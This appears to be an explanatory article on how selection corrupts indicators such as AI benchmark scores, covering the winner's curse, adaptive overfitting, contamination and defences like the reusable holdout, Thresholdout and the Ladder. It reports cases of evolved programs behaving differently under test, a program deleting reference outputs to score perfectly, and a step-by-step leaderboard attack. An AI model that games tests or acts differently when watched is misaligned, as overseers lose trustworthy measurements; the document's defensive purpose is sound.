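# Statistical and institutional designs that protect indicators from corruption by selection

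## How selection alone can corrupt an indicator

An indicator is a measured quantity that people use as a sign of a quality they cannot observe directly. An exam mark is an indicator of what a student knows. A score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with an agreed way of marking them, is an indicator of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do or how safely it behaves. Universities admit students by their marks, companies buy the top-scoring system, and developers keep the version that scored best and build the next one from it. Selection pressure is the effect of repeatedly keeping what scores well on an indicator and discarding the rest. Selection keeps high scores whether they come from the quality the indicator stands for, from luck, or from a quirk of the test.

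The best-known statement of the problem is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark, and Marilyn Strathern popularized the version most people now know, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target (*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, 2025). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the mechanisms behind the law into four kinds. In the regressional kind, a score equals the true quality plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for high noise. In the extremal kind, selection reaches unusual cases where the old relation between score and quality no longer holds. In the causal kind, the person in charge intervenes in a way that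 breaks this relation, as a teacher may do by drilling exam technique. Only the adversarial kind requires an agent with its own goals who works against the measure.

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) presents a computer model of laboratories that never cheat but differ in how carefully they work. Careless methods yield more publishable positive results, many of them false, and the laboratories that publish most send out the most students, who take the methods with them. Over the generations, methods get worse and the share of false findings rises, though no scientist in the model decides to lower standards. Replication slows the decline but does not stop it. The paper also collects 44 reviews of published work in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small real effect, and that figure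 did not improve over the period, despite repeated complaints. This record cannot separate blind selection from scientists knowingly choosing easier methods, but the model shows that blind selection would have been enough to produce it.

The usual precaution is a holdout, which is data that developers keep out of development and use only to check results. If a team finishes one model and then checks it once on a holdout, the score is as likely to be too low as too high. This is no longer true when the team uses the holdout to choose among models.

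### Twenty-five equal models

Suppose 25 AI models each have a true accuracy of 70%, meaning each would correctly answer 70% of an endless supply of similar questions. All of them take the same 500-question test. Each model's score will usually differ slightly from 70% by chance, just as 500 coin tosses seldom give exactly 250 heads. The typical difference, called the standard error, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. A model chosen before the test will therefore typically score between about 68% and 72%.

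The model at the top of the table is different because it was selected by its score. If the 25 errors are independent, the largest is on average 1.97 standard errors above zero, so the best score should be about 74%. Although each of the 25 scores was an unbiased measurement, the winner's four-point lead over its true accuracy is due to luck, and its expected score on 500 new questions is 70%. This is the winner's curse, the tendency of the best of many noisy scores to overstate true quality. The name comes from the study of auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

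The size of the overstatement depends on the number of items, the number of models and how strongly the models' errors are correlated. In every row below, each model's true accuracy is still 70%.

| Models | Items | Correlation between models' errors | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 500 | 0 | 74.0% |
| 25 | 2,000 | 0 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 500 | 0 | 75.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0 | about 76.5% |
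| 25 | 500 | 0.5 | 72.8% |
| 25 | 500 | 0.9 | 71.3% |

Quadrupling the number of test items halves the overstatement. Adding models increases it slowly, roughly as √(2 ln *k*) for a large number *k* of models. Models often get the same questions wrong, so a test that happens to contain few of those questions raises every score together. Only the error specific to each model affects which one wins, and when errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of that part is √(1 − ρ) times that of the total error. Correlated errors therefore shrink the winner's curse, but all the scores can still be too high or too low together on the particular test used.

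Real models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and that accurate models do so more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These figures can't be used to estimate ρ, because they describe which wrong answers the models gave, while the table depends on which questions they missed. The Colombian test also gives more direct evidence of shared mistakes. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although independent mistakes would largely have cancelled out.

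Real models also differ in ability, which further reduces the curse. Suppose true accuracies follow a bell curve around 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the measurement error. A model that scores 76% then has an expected true accuracy of 73%, half as far above the average as its score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that bell-shaped errors do only mild harm, but that when extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, the very highest scorers can be worse than those just below them. An average over 500 properly marked items has no such extreme errors, but a broken marking scheme can produce them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes a program that deleted the files holding the correct outputs, after which the scoring rule gave it and all its rivals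 perfect marks.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much selection inflates the top score on real leaderboards. They drew many smaller samples of tasks from a benchmark, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on that sample exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled that excess to the size of the full test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks with 173 entries at the time, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and the method lowered their score by 0.9 points. This is far less than the four points in the worked example, as expected when abilities differ and errors correlate. Still, of the 13 times the record on that benchmark rose during 2025, 7 were by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was on a test with only 50 items.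 To check the method, the team ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The average error in the leader's score was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. They warn that the method can overcorrect when true differences are about as large as the noise, which is usually the case near the top of a crowded leaderboard.

### Three routes to a misleading score

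In the worked example, selection corrupts the indicator by picking the luckiest candidate. This requires only several candidates and one noisy test, and it can happen even if the candidates were fixed long before anyone wrote the questions. A developer who tries ten variants in private and publishes the best score is doing the same thing. This practice is central to the dispute over Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots by users' votes. Xu and colleagues point out that the bias persists on private benchmarks because it comes from sampling noise.

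Tuning to feedback goes further, because the scores of earlier candidates shape later candidates. Statisticians call this adaptive analysis, in which later questions to a dataset depend on the answers to earlier ones. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that once a team modifies a model in response to a holdout score, the model depends on the holdout data, and the reasoning that made the holdout trustworthy no longer applies. Suppose someone who knows nothing about a subject fills in a 500-item true-or-false test by tossing coins and learns the total score, about 250. They then change one answer at a time and ask for the new total, keeping the change if the total rose and undoing it if it fell. After 500 such questions, they have a perfect answer sheet without having studied the subject. An automated search that keeps whatever raises the score can drift the same way without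 anyone intending to cheat. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, found this in programs for graphics chips, where 16 of 53 apparent gains failed on settings outside the search.

The effect is milder in ordinary practice. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt search, in which software tries many wordings of a model's instructions and keeps the ones that score well. On mathematics and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the winning prompt's score on the items used to choose it was 1 to 3 points above the reference value, averaged over eleven models. Part of that gap arises because the reference value gives weight to all the shortlisted prompts, not only the winner. When the researchers repeatedly chose the winner on one half of the items and scored it on the other, the gap shrank by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is probably closer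 to the inflation caused by reusing items. Only the final choice from the shortlist used those items, and a search that used them at every step would have had more opportunity to fit them.

The remaining route is contamination, the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It lets the model recall answers it should have worked out. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), including a single copy of a mathematics test in the training data was enough to give small models a lower error than their scaling trend had predicted for unlimited computing power. These models had at most 344 million parameters, very few by current standards, so the size of the effect may not be the same in larger models. There are signs of contamination in large systems too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes audits in which,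 in 23% of its attempts, a coding agent stated hidden test requirements that nobody had given it, while its predecessor never did.

Contamination can happen without selection, but selection makes it worse, because a developer who compares several training mixtures and keeps the one with the best benchmark score will tend to keep the one that contains the benchmark, whether or not anyone notices. One way to detect contamination is to reword each question without changing the skill it needs and check whether the model does better on the original. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) uses this comparison and reports the result in its title. That result is some comfort to a buyer who only wants to know which model is better, but an inflated score can still mislead a regulator who asks whether a model clears a fixed mark.

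### Fresh questions and wrong questions

The adaptivity gap is the part of a score that comes from tuning or choosing candidates on the same test items, and it disappears on new items of the same kind. All four surplus points in the worked example are adaptivity gap. If a model scores well and then does worse on 500 new questions of the same kind, part of its original score was specific to the old questions. The drop alone isn't enough to tell whether tuning or contamination caused it, because memorised answers don't help on new questions either.

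If a model's score holds up on new questions of the same kind, the model is good at those questions, but they may not be the right ones to ask. Construct validity is the degree to which doing well on a given kind of question reflects the quality one cares about. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A model could do equally well on the next few years' exams, and its scores would still be weak evidence of how it handles large, awkward numbers. With 29 expert reviewers, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity.

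The collection of digital evolution anecdotes includes a purer case. Researchers evolved small neural networks that were supposed to learn, within a lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best performers had almost no internal connections and used little of their input. The experimenters had always presented food and poison alternately, so these networks could score well by alternating between eating and refusing. Testing them on any number of new foods and poisons in the same order would not have changed their scores. Shuffling the order fixed the problem by changing the kind of test.

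The two failures add up in a simple way, if one imagines the quality wanted on the same scale as the score:

reported score − quality wanted = (reported score − expected score on fresh items) + (expected score on fresh items − quality wanted)

Luck, tuning and memorised items belong to the first bracket, and construct validity concerns the second. A design that protects or replaces test items can reduce the first bracket to zero without changing the second. Some forms of absorption also belong to the second. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes models that do well on newly written word problems because the template is familiar, but fail when someone alters the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. No item leaked, and scores would not drop on new items built on the old template.

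### Selection and deception

Selection can produce results that look like deception, although deception, as used here, requires a tested system that aims to give the tester a false belief, and selection requires no aims. An experiment by Charles Ofria, also in the digital evolution collection, is close to the boundary between the two. Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. He had used the same inputs in every test, and the programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, which kept them from being deleted.

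None of these programs had a purpose; variants that happened to halt on the test inputs simply survived. But an observer with only the test results could not have told them from deceptive programs, which would also behave well when tested and differently elsewhere. Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment, and the programs evolved to perform the rate-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the normal environment. Blind selection can exploit only gaps that earlier tests happened to reward, whereas a system that reasons about its testers could prepare for a check nobody has run yet. A defence that works against blind selection may therefore fail against such a system.

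### Four designs

The reusable holdout counters tuning to feedback by putting an algorithm between the analyst and the held-out data. The algorithm limits what each answer reveals, so the data stay valid over many questions, even when the analyst bases new questions on earlier answers. A query budget caps how often or in how much detail anyone may consult a metric, which slows tuning more crudely and also leaves fewer candidates from which to pick the luckiest. Organisers can keep a test set private, withholding the items from those they test, which makes it harder to absorb the test's content. They can also rotate the set, replacing items on a schedule or after a set amount of use, which also removes whatever developers gained by tuning to the old ones. Randomized audits closely check cases, times or subjects chosen by chance. They counter tuning to a predictable check because nobody can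 fit a system to the particular cases an auditor has not yet drawn.

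## The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes how to build a reusable holdout. Developers may use their training data however they like, but they can query the holdout only through an algorithm that limits what each answer reveals.

### The statistical query model

Most of the theory of adaptive analysis concerns a game between a gatekeeper and an analyst. The gatekeeper (a person or a program) holds *n* items drawn independently from some population. The analyst, who can't see the items, asks *k* questions, called statistical queries, one at a time. Each question is a rule that gives every possible item a number between 0 and 1, and the analyst wants to know the rule's average over the population. To ask about a model's accuracy, for example, the analyst uses a rule that gives 1 to every item the model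 gets right and 0 to every other item. The gatekeeper succeeds if all *k* answers fall within a tolerance α of the population averages. A gatekeeper that reports the exact averages over the hidden items can still fail, because those items may not be typical of the population.

If the analyst writes down all *k* questions before hearing any answer, reporting the plain averages works well. Hoeffding's inequality is a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws can stray from its expected value. It implies that one answer misses by more than α with probability at most 2·exp(−2α²*n*). The chance that any of the *k* answers misses is at most *k* times as large, which is how Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, state the bound. Setting it equal to an acceptable failure probability β and solving for *n* gives

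*n* = ln(2*k*/β) / (2α²)

With a tolerance of 10 percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, answering one question requires 185 items, answering 1,000 requires 530, and answering a million requires 876. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions requires about 115 more items.

This reasoning fails once the analyst sees each answer before choosing the next question, because Hoeffding's inequality applies only to rules chosen without knowledge of the sample. Counting every question the analyst might ask is a poor repair. If each answer can take 100 values, *k* answers can lead to 100^*k* different next questions, and the logarithm of that number grows in proportion to *k*. Very precise answers make the problem worse, and *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) points out that a single answer of unlimited precision can encode the whole dataset.

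The safe remedy is to use new items for every question, but a thousand questions then need 530 items each, or 530,000 in all. If the questions had been written in advance, the same 530 items would have been enough for all of them.

### The majority-vote attack

A simple attack shows how badly plain averages can fail. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items, and nothing about an item hints at its answer, so no method can be right more than half the time on new items. Someone writes 400 classifiers, programs that assign each item to a category, and each one tosses a coin for every item. The attack has three steps.

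1. The attacker submits all 400 and reads their scores. A typical classifier gets about 500 items right, and on average its total is 12.6 items away from 500 in one direction or the other.
2. The attacker reverses every classifier that scored below half, swapping its yeses and noes. One that had 487 right answers now has 513. The average score of the 400 is now 51.3%.
3. The attacker combines the classifiers into one that goes with the majority on each item. On any test item, the right votes should outnumber the wrong ones by about 10, with a standard deviation of 20. The majority is therefore right on about 69% of the items.

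The votes are still coin tosses on new items, so the combined classifier's true accuracy is 50%, and all 19 extra points are adaptivity gap. In general, the reported score is about Φ(√(2*k*/π*n*)), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve below the point *z* standard deviations above its mean. The score would be 79% with 1,000 coin-flip classifiers and 94% with 4,000.

The first 400 questions are harmless on their own, since the attacker could have written them all in advance. Someone who picked the best of the 400 would expect a score of about 54.7% because of the ordinary winner's curse. The rest of the inflation in the attacker's score comes from question 401, the only one that depends on earlier answers.

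Blum and Hardt call this the boosting attack. Their version discards the losing classifiers, whereas the version above reverses them. They proved that the inflation grows at least in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), even if every answer is wrong by as much as 1/√*n*, or about 3 points on this test, so light rounding does not prevent the attack. Ordinary reuse of test sets has done far less harm, but a guarantee meant to hold for any analyst has to cover this attack too.

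### Why private answers cannot be overfitted

The attack adds up hundreds of faint traces of individual items. The reusable holdout hides those traces with differential privacy, which computer scientists devised so that organisations could publish statistics about people without exposing anyone's record. An algorithm *M* is differentially private if replacing any single item in its dataset barely changes the probability of any output:

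Pr[*M*(*S*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*S*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

This must hold for all datasets *S* and *S*′ that differ in one item and for every set *E* of possible outputs, with δ as a tiny allowance for exceptions. If ε = 0.05 and δ = 0, changing one item makes every outcome at most about 5% more likely. An average over 1,000 items moves by at most 0.001 when one item changes, so a gatekeeper can hide the change by adding random noise much larger than 0.001.

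To see why this prevents overfitting, suppose δ is zero and the analyst chooses a classifier after receiving many private answers.

1. The answers are all the analyst knows about the holdout. The final choice of classifier is therefore differentially private too, however the analyst used the answers.
2. Pick one holdout item and imagine that, before the first question, someone had replaced it with a new item from the population. The probability of ending up with any particular classifier would change by a factor of at most e^ε.
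3. In this imagined history, the original item had no influence on the classifier. It is just another item from the population, so the chance that the classifier gets it right equals the classifier's expected true accuracy.
4. In the real history, the chance of getting that item right can therefore be at most e^ε times the expected true accuracy.
5. The same goes for every other item in the holdout. On average, then, the holdout score exceeds the true accuracy by a factor of at most e^ε, which for ε = 0.05 means about 5 points at most.

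Exact answers fail at the second step, because changing one item can change a reported total with certainty.

Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, attribute the idea that privacy limits average inflation to Frank McSherry. A gatekeeper must also keep every answer close to the population value in nearly every run, and the paper gives a short proof that differential privacy can ensure this too. After the last answer, the proof replaces the holdout with another one, drawn at random from all the holdouts that could have produced the same conversation, each weighted by its probability. This swap makes no statistical difference, so if the answers reliably match the original holdout, they must reliably match the substitute too. Because the gatekeeper gave the answers before the substitute was drawn, they can match it reliably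 only if they lie close to the average over all possible substitutes. Differential privacy then ensures that the conversation revealed too little to pull this average far from the population value.

The guarantee covers all *k* answers together, including the highest. So if a team picks its winner by the gatekeeper's answers, luck and tuning combined can inflate the winning score by at most α, except in the unlikely case that the guarantee fails.

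Privacy loss also adds up predictably over a series of answers. As Google Research explains, the series remains private even when each answer influences the next question. If the gatekeeper adds noise of typical size σ to each average, the combined ε after *k* answers is roughly √*k*/(*n*σ). It grows with the square root of *k* because the separate leaks partly cancel, like steps in a random walk. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, show how the classic sample size follows. Keeping overfitting within α requires both ε and σ to be at most about α, which gives *n* ≈ √*k*/α², leaving out logarithmic factors. For a fixed α, the number of questions a holdout can answer therefore grows roughly as the square of its size, so doubling the holdout allows about four times as many.

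### Thresholdout, line by line

Adding noise to every answer is wasteful if most answers only confirm the result from the training data. Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, checks every question against the holdout but discloses a holdout value only when the training data would mislead. It needs a training set, a holdout, a threshold *T*, a noise scale σ, and a budget *B*, the number of times it may disclose a holdout value. All the noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and has an average size equal to its scale.

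1. Draw noise of scale 2σ and add it to *T*. The sum is the noisy threshold.
2. When a question arrives, look at the budget. If it is used up, refuse to answer this question and all later ones.
3. Otherwise, compute the average of the question's rule on the training set and on the holdout, and take the absolute difference between the two.
4. Draw new noise of scale 4σ and add it to the noisy threshold.
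5. If the difference is no larger than this sum, return the training average exactly as it is. The budget stays the same.
6. If the difference is larger, return the holdout average plus new noise of scale σ. Subtract one from the budget and draw a new noisy threshold as in line 1.

Suppose *T* is 4 points and the noise is small. If a model scores 78% in training and 76% on the holdout, the reusable holdout returns 78% without using any of the budget. If a model has memorised its training data and scores 95% in training but 76% on the holdout, it returns about 76% and uses one unit of the budget.

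The analyst learns from line 5 only that the two averages are close. The comparison still needs noise, because without it an analyst could adjust a question's training average up or down until the response changed, and so work out the holdout average precisely. Thresholdout loses some accuracy by revealing so little, because an answer from line 5 can be wrong by about *T*.

The majority-vote attack fails against this algorithm if both sets are large enough. With 10,000 items in each set, a coin-flip classifier's average scores on the two sets would almost never differ by 4 points, so the attacker would receive only training scores, which contain no information about the holdout's answers.

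Only line 6 uses up the budget, so the total number of questions can be very large. Dwork and colleagues proved that it can grow exponentially with *n*, as long as fewer than roughly *n*² questions overfit the training set. The training set only supplies a first guess for each answer, and any other source of guesses would do. Dwork and colleagues also describe a one-sided version that reacts only when the training average is too high, since that is usually the error people worry about.

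### The 2015 experiment

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* includes a simulation in which an analyst received 20,000 records, half for training and half as a holdout. Each record had 10,000 numerical attributes and a label of +1 or −1, all drawn at random and independently, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new records. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label, in both sets, had the same sign and was at least one standard deviation from zero. The analyst then predicted the label by a vote among the kept attributes with the strongest correlations in the training set.

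Checking each attribute against held-out data, which seems like good practice, caused the trouble here because the analyst then scored the finished classifier on the same holdout. With 500 attributes, the classifier's average score over 100 runs was above 63% on both the training set and the holdout, but a new set of 10,000 records showed that it had no predictive value. When the analyst had to access the holdout through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04 and noise of 0.01, the reported accuracy was correct to within the 4 percentage points that the threshold allows.

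In a second version, 20 of the attributes were shifted slightly towards the label, enough for an ideal classifier to be right about 61% of the time. The analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier, so the protection had not hidden the real signal.

The experiment used less noise and a smaller threshold than the proof requires, and the noise was Gaussian, whereas the proof assumes Laplace noise. The result therefore shows that Thresholdout can stop one common way of overfitting at a realistic size, but it does not show that the formal guarantee is useful at that size.

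### Limits no gatekeeper can escape

Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman in 2014, and Thomas Steinke and Ullman in 2015, proved that the square law is close to the best practically possible. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can correctly answer many more than *n*² adaptive questions from an adversary who knows the population. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) outlines the method. The adversary encrypts each question so that the gatekeeper can read the rule's values only for the items in its own sample. The gatekeeper then has to base its answers on those items, and over many questions the answers reveal which items it holds. Once the adversary knows the sample, it can write a question that fits only the sample.

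These results rule out any efficient gatekeeper that stays reliable for every user over an unlimited number of questions. They are a poor guide to how soon an ordinary team would get misleading answers, because real developers don't encrypt their questions. A gatekeeper with unlimited computing time can safely answer far more than *n*² questions if there are not too many possible items, but it would be useless in practice.

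Below that ceiling, it was still possible to reduce the number of items needed for a given tolerance. Gribelyuk and colleagues proved in November 2026 that about √*k*/α + 1/α² items are enough to answer *k* questions within a tolerance of α, which nearly matches the lower bounds. For a million questions and a tolerance of 1 point, the old formula gives 10 million items and the new one 110,000. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the requirement scales, not how many items an organiser should collect.

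### The generic holdout

A gatekeeper can answer far more questions if it reveals less. Nakkiran and Błasiok propose in *The Generic Holdout* that it report only whether a hypothesis passes or fails, and that the analyst stop once a few have passed. Under this rule, the number of false hypotheses a holdout can reject grows exponentially with its size. In Thresholdout, by comparison, each hypothesis that fits the training data but not the holdout uses up a unit of budget.

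The reason is easiest to see when the analyst stops at the first pass. Every answer before then is "fail", so the analyst could have written the whole list of questions in advance, and the smaller data requirement for such questions applies again. Each additional pass allowed before stopping makes the later questions harder to predict, but a few passes among thousands of questions add little uncertainty. The Ladder, a leaderboard rule that announces a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best, relies on the same fact.

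Reporting only pass or fail gives no protection if both results are common. The majority-vote attack uses only whether each score is above half, so it would work with 400 pass-or-fail answers if the pass mark were 50%. The generic holdout therefore suits a scientist looking for one real effect among many false leads, who can keep a second holdout to measure the effect once found. It is a poor fit for a leaderboard, where everyone wants a score and many entries deserve to pass.

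### Large constants

The most serious objection to the reusable holdout is that its guarantees become useful only with very large samples. The table shows how many items are needed to keep every answer within 10 points with 95% confidence. The first two columns of item counts use the formula for questions written in advance. The last column uses Jung and colleagues' formula for a gatekeeper who adds Gaussian noise to every answer.

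| Questions | Written in advance | Adaptive, new items for each | Adaptive, one holdout with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 415 | 41,500 | about 80,000 |
| 1,000 | 530 | 530,000 | about 270,000 |
| 10,000 | 645 | 6.45 million | about 0.9 million |

Up to about 300 questions, an organiser would do better to divide the items into batches and use each batch once. Above that number the noisy holdout works better, but at that point both methods need well over 100,000 items, and the benchmarks discussed so far have at most a few thousand. The published guarantee for Thresholdout requires even more, about 1.7 million holdout items per unit of budget for 1,000 questions at the same tolerance and confidence.

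These figures describe what mathematicians can prove against the worst possible analyst, and actual performance can be much better. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, ran Thresholdout against a simulated analyst who asked 40,000 questions. With more than 5,000 items, it kept every answer within 10 points, although no known theorem gave a meaningful guarantee at those sizes. However, the test was fairly mild, because only about 200 of the questions were hard ones built to exploit earlier answers.

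Rogers and colleagues suggest a method, Guess and Check, that achieves some of this performance with a guarantee. The gatekeeper divides the hidden data in two and gives one part to any procedure that can guess an answer and a margin of error, such as Thresholdout. The gatekeeper then checks each guess against the other part and releases it if the two agree closely enough. If they don't, the gatekeeper releases a rounded value from the second part and has to be more cautious from then on. The stated margins are valid however the guesses were made, and good guesses do little to limit later queries. Against the same simulated analyst, Guess and Check did better than separate batches when there were about 2,000 items or more. A large benchmark can have that many, though a more aggressive analyst would cause more failed checks, and the method would stop being useful sooner.

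### Noise on small tests

On a small test, enough noise to stop an attacker can also hide the differences that honest users want to see. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) reports that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3/√*n* mostly neutralizes the majority-vote attack. On the 1,000-item test, that noise would cut the combined classifier's score on the hidden items from 69% to about 53%. But its standard deviation would be 9.5 percentage points, so a developer who wanted to know whether a change had improved a model by 2 points would learn almost nothing from one reported score. Averaging repeated scores would reduce the noise, but it would also bring back the leak that the noise was meant to prevent.

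Reducing the same noise to 1 point takes 90,000 items. Thresholdout adds no noise to most answers, but its threshold still makes them imprecise by several points. On a test of a few hundred expensive items, a developer can use the reusable holdout to check whether a model has badly overfitted its training data, but not to rank two good models that are a point apart.

### Reliance on one gatekeeper

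The proofs assume that every answer about the holdout comes from a single gatekeeper that keeps count. If two organisations hold copies of the same items and run separate gatekeepers, an analyst who consults both can combine the information they leak, and neither budget reflects the total. The same happens when one person asks through several accounts that each have their own budget.

When users share one budget, any of them can use it up. A classifier that memorizes the training answers and guesses on everything else scores 100% in training and about 50% on a yes-or-no holdout. Each such submission uses one unit of Thresholdout's budget, so a careless or hostile team could shut the holdout down for everybody. To prevent this, the gatekeeper would have to ration each team's access, which again requires knowing who is asking.

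The gatekeeper must also keep its noise secret. Cohen and colleagues proved that, against an analyst with unlimited computing power, a gatekeeper without private randomness can fail after roughly *n* questions, far fewer than *n*², and one with *b* random bits can fail after roughly *n* + *b*. Against analysts with realistic computing power, ordinary cryptographic pseudorandom numbers are enough, so the secrecy requirement is easy to meet in practice unless someone leaks the numbers.

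No theorem prevents a gatekeeper from cheating. A company that runs the algorithm on its own computers can also read the holdout items, and an outsider couldn't tell from the published answers that it had. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that scientific journals could keep the holdout for researchers who submit papers. A journal gains less from a good result than the researchers do, but it would have to store the data safely and run the tests.

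### What the design needs

The reusable holdout works best when items are plentiful and easy to produce, there are many questions, and a tolerance of several points is acceptable. The organiser has to set the tolerance and the budget before the first question, and have new items ready for when the budget runs out. Developers must have no access to the items except through the gatekeeper. If copies get into the training data, a model can depend on the holdout even if its developers never query the gatekeeper.

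The answer to each question must also depend little on any single item, as with an average over 10,000 items. Asking for the worst response among the 10,000 would not work, because replacing one item could change the answer completely, and noise large enough to hide that change would make the answer meaningless. Safety testers who care about rare disasters would have to ask how often they occur, and accept that the noise may be larger than a very low frequency.

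Finally, the items must be independent draws from the population of interest. Nearly all the theory assumes independence, and *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) notes that much less is known about correlated data. In an extreme case, a source might produce all zeros half the time and all ones the other half, so a sample of any size would be badly wrong about the average, even if the analyst asked only one question. Benchmarks can have a milder form of this problem when many items share a template, a source text or a software project. If 1,000 items consist of 100 groups of ten near-copies, their average is only about as reliable as one over 100 independent items. The privacy protection weakens too, because hiding the influence of a whole group takes about ten times as much noise as hiding that of one item. If the items come from the wrong population,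 the problem of construct validity remains even when the gatekeeper's answers are accurate.

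## Limits on how often a metric answers and how much it reveals

Most organisers who protect a test from tuning limit the number of queries. This query budget is simpler than the reusable holdout, needs no added noise, and can give a useful guarantee on tests of a few thousand items.

### Counting what a developer could learn

Suppose a developer asks *k* yes-or-no questions about a hidden test, such as whether a model scores above 80%, and uses the answers to choose a final model. If the developer's whole method is fixed in advance, including any coin tosses, the final model depends on the hidden items only through those answers. There are at most 2^*k* possible sequences of answers, so the method can produce at most 2^*k* different models, which could in principle all be listed before anyone looked at the test.

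Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies again, as it does to any list written in advance, with 2^*k* in place of the number of questions. Solving for the tolerance α on *n* items, with β as the acceptable failure probability, gives

α = √((ln(2/β) + *k* ln 2) / (2*n*))

For 1,000 items and 95% confidence, the bound on the error is 4.3 percentage points if the developer gets no feedback, 9.4 points after 20 answers and 19.1 points after 100. When the number of answers *k* is large, the bound grows roughly in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *n* is the number of items.

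The bound is a worst case, but with 100 yes-or-no answers on 1,000 items, the majority-vote attack would inflate a score by about 10 points, roughly half of what the bound permits.

Counting works well for a few short answers, but its bound soon becomes too loose to justify thousands of detailed ones. Keeping the final score within 10 points after 100 yes-or-no answers takes about 3,650 items, whereas the noisy holdout needed about 80,000 items to give 100 numerical answers at the same tolerance.

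The same arithmetic shows why making answers coarser can help as much as giving fewer of them. An answer with *m* possible values counts as log₂ *m* yes-or-no answers. An exact score on 1,000 items can take 1,001 values, so it counts as about ten yes-or-no answers. The table gives the bound in percentage points, again for 1,000 items and 95% confidence.

| Answers | Yes or no | Score to the nearest 10 points | Exact score |
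|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 11.8 | 19.1 |
| 20 | 9.4 | 16.1 | 26.6 |
| 100 | 19.1 | 34.9 | 58.9 |

An organiser who allows ten submissions and reports exact scores therefore can't guarantee more protection than one who allows a hundred and reports only pass or fail. Rounding has to be drastic to make much difference, since a score rounded to the nearest whole point still reveals as much as nearly seven yes-or-no answers. Blum and Hardt wrote in 2015 that the contest site Kaggle relied mainly on limiting how often entrants could submit, and rounded scores to the fifth decimal place.

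Predictable answers reveal even less. If a developer asks 1,000 yes-or-no questions but at most five answers can be "yes", there are about 8 trillion possible sequences of answers, roughly as many as 43 unrestricted questions would allow. The bound is then 12.9 points, compared with 59 points if there were no limit on the number of yeses.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder makes answers predictable by publishing a team's score only when it clearly beats that team's previous best. The organiser runs a separate copy for each team.

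1. Choose a margin η, and start with no record.
2. Score each new submission on the hidden items without showing anyone the result.
3. If the score beats the team's record by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new record.
4. Otherwise, publish the old record again.

Suppose the margin is 2 points and the record is 70%. A team whose model scores 71.5% sees 70%, and so does a team whose model scores 40%. A team whose model scores 73.1% sees 74%.

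The record can rise only about 1/η times before it reaches 100%. To reconstruct everything a team has learned, one needs to know only which submissions raised the record and to what value. That takes about (1/η)·log(*k*/η) bits (a bit being one yes-or-no answer), however the team chose its submissions. A larger margin leaks less but makes the published record coarser. Ignoring constants and smaller terms, the two sources of error balance when

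η ≈ (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3)

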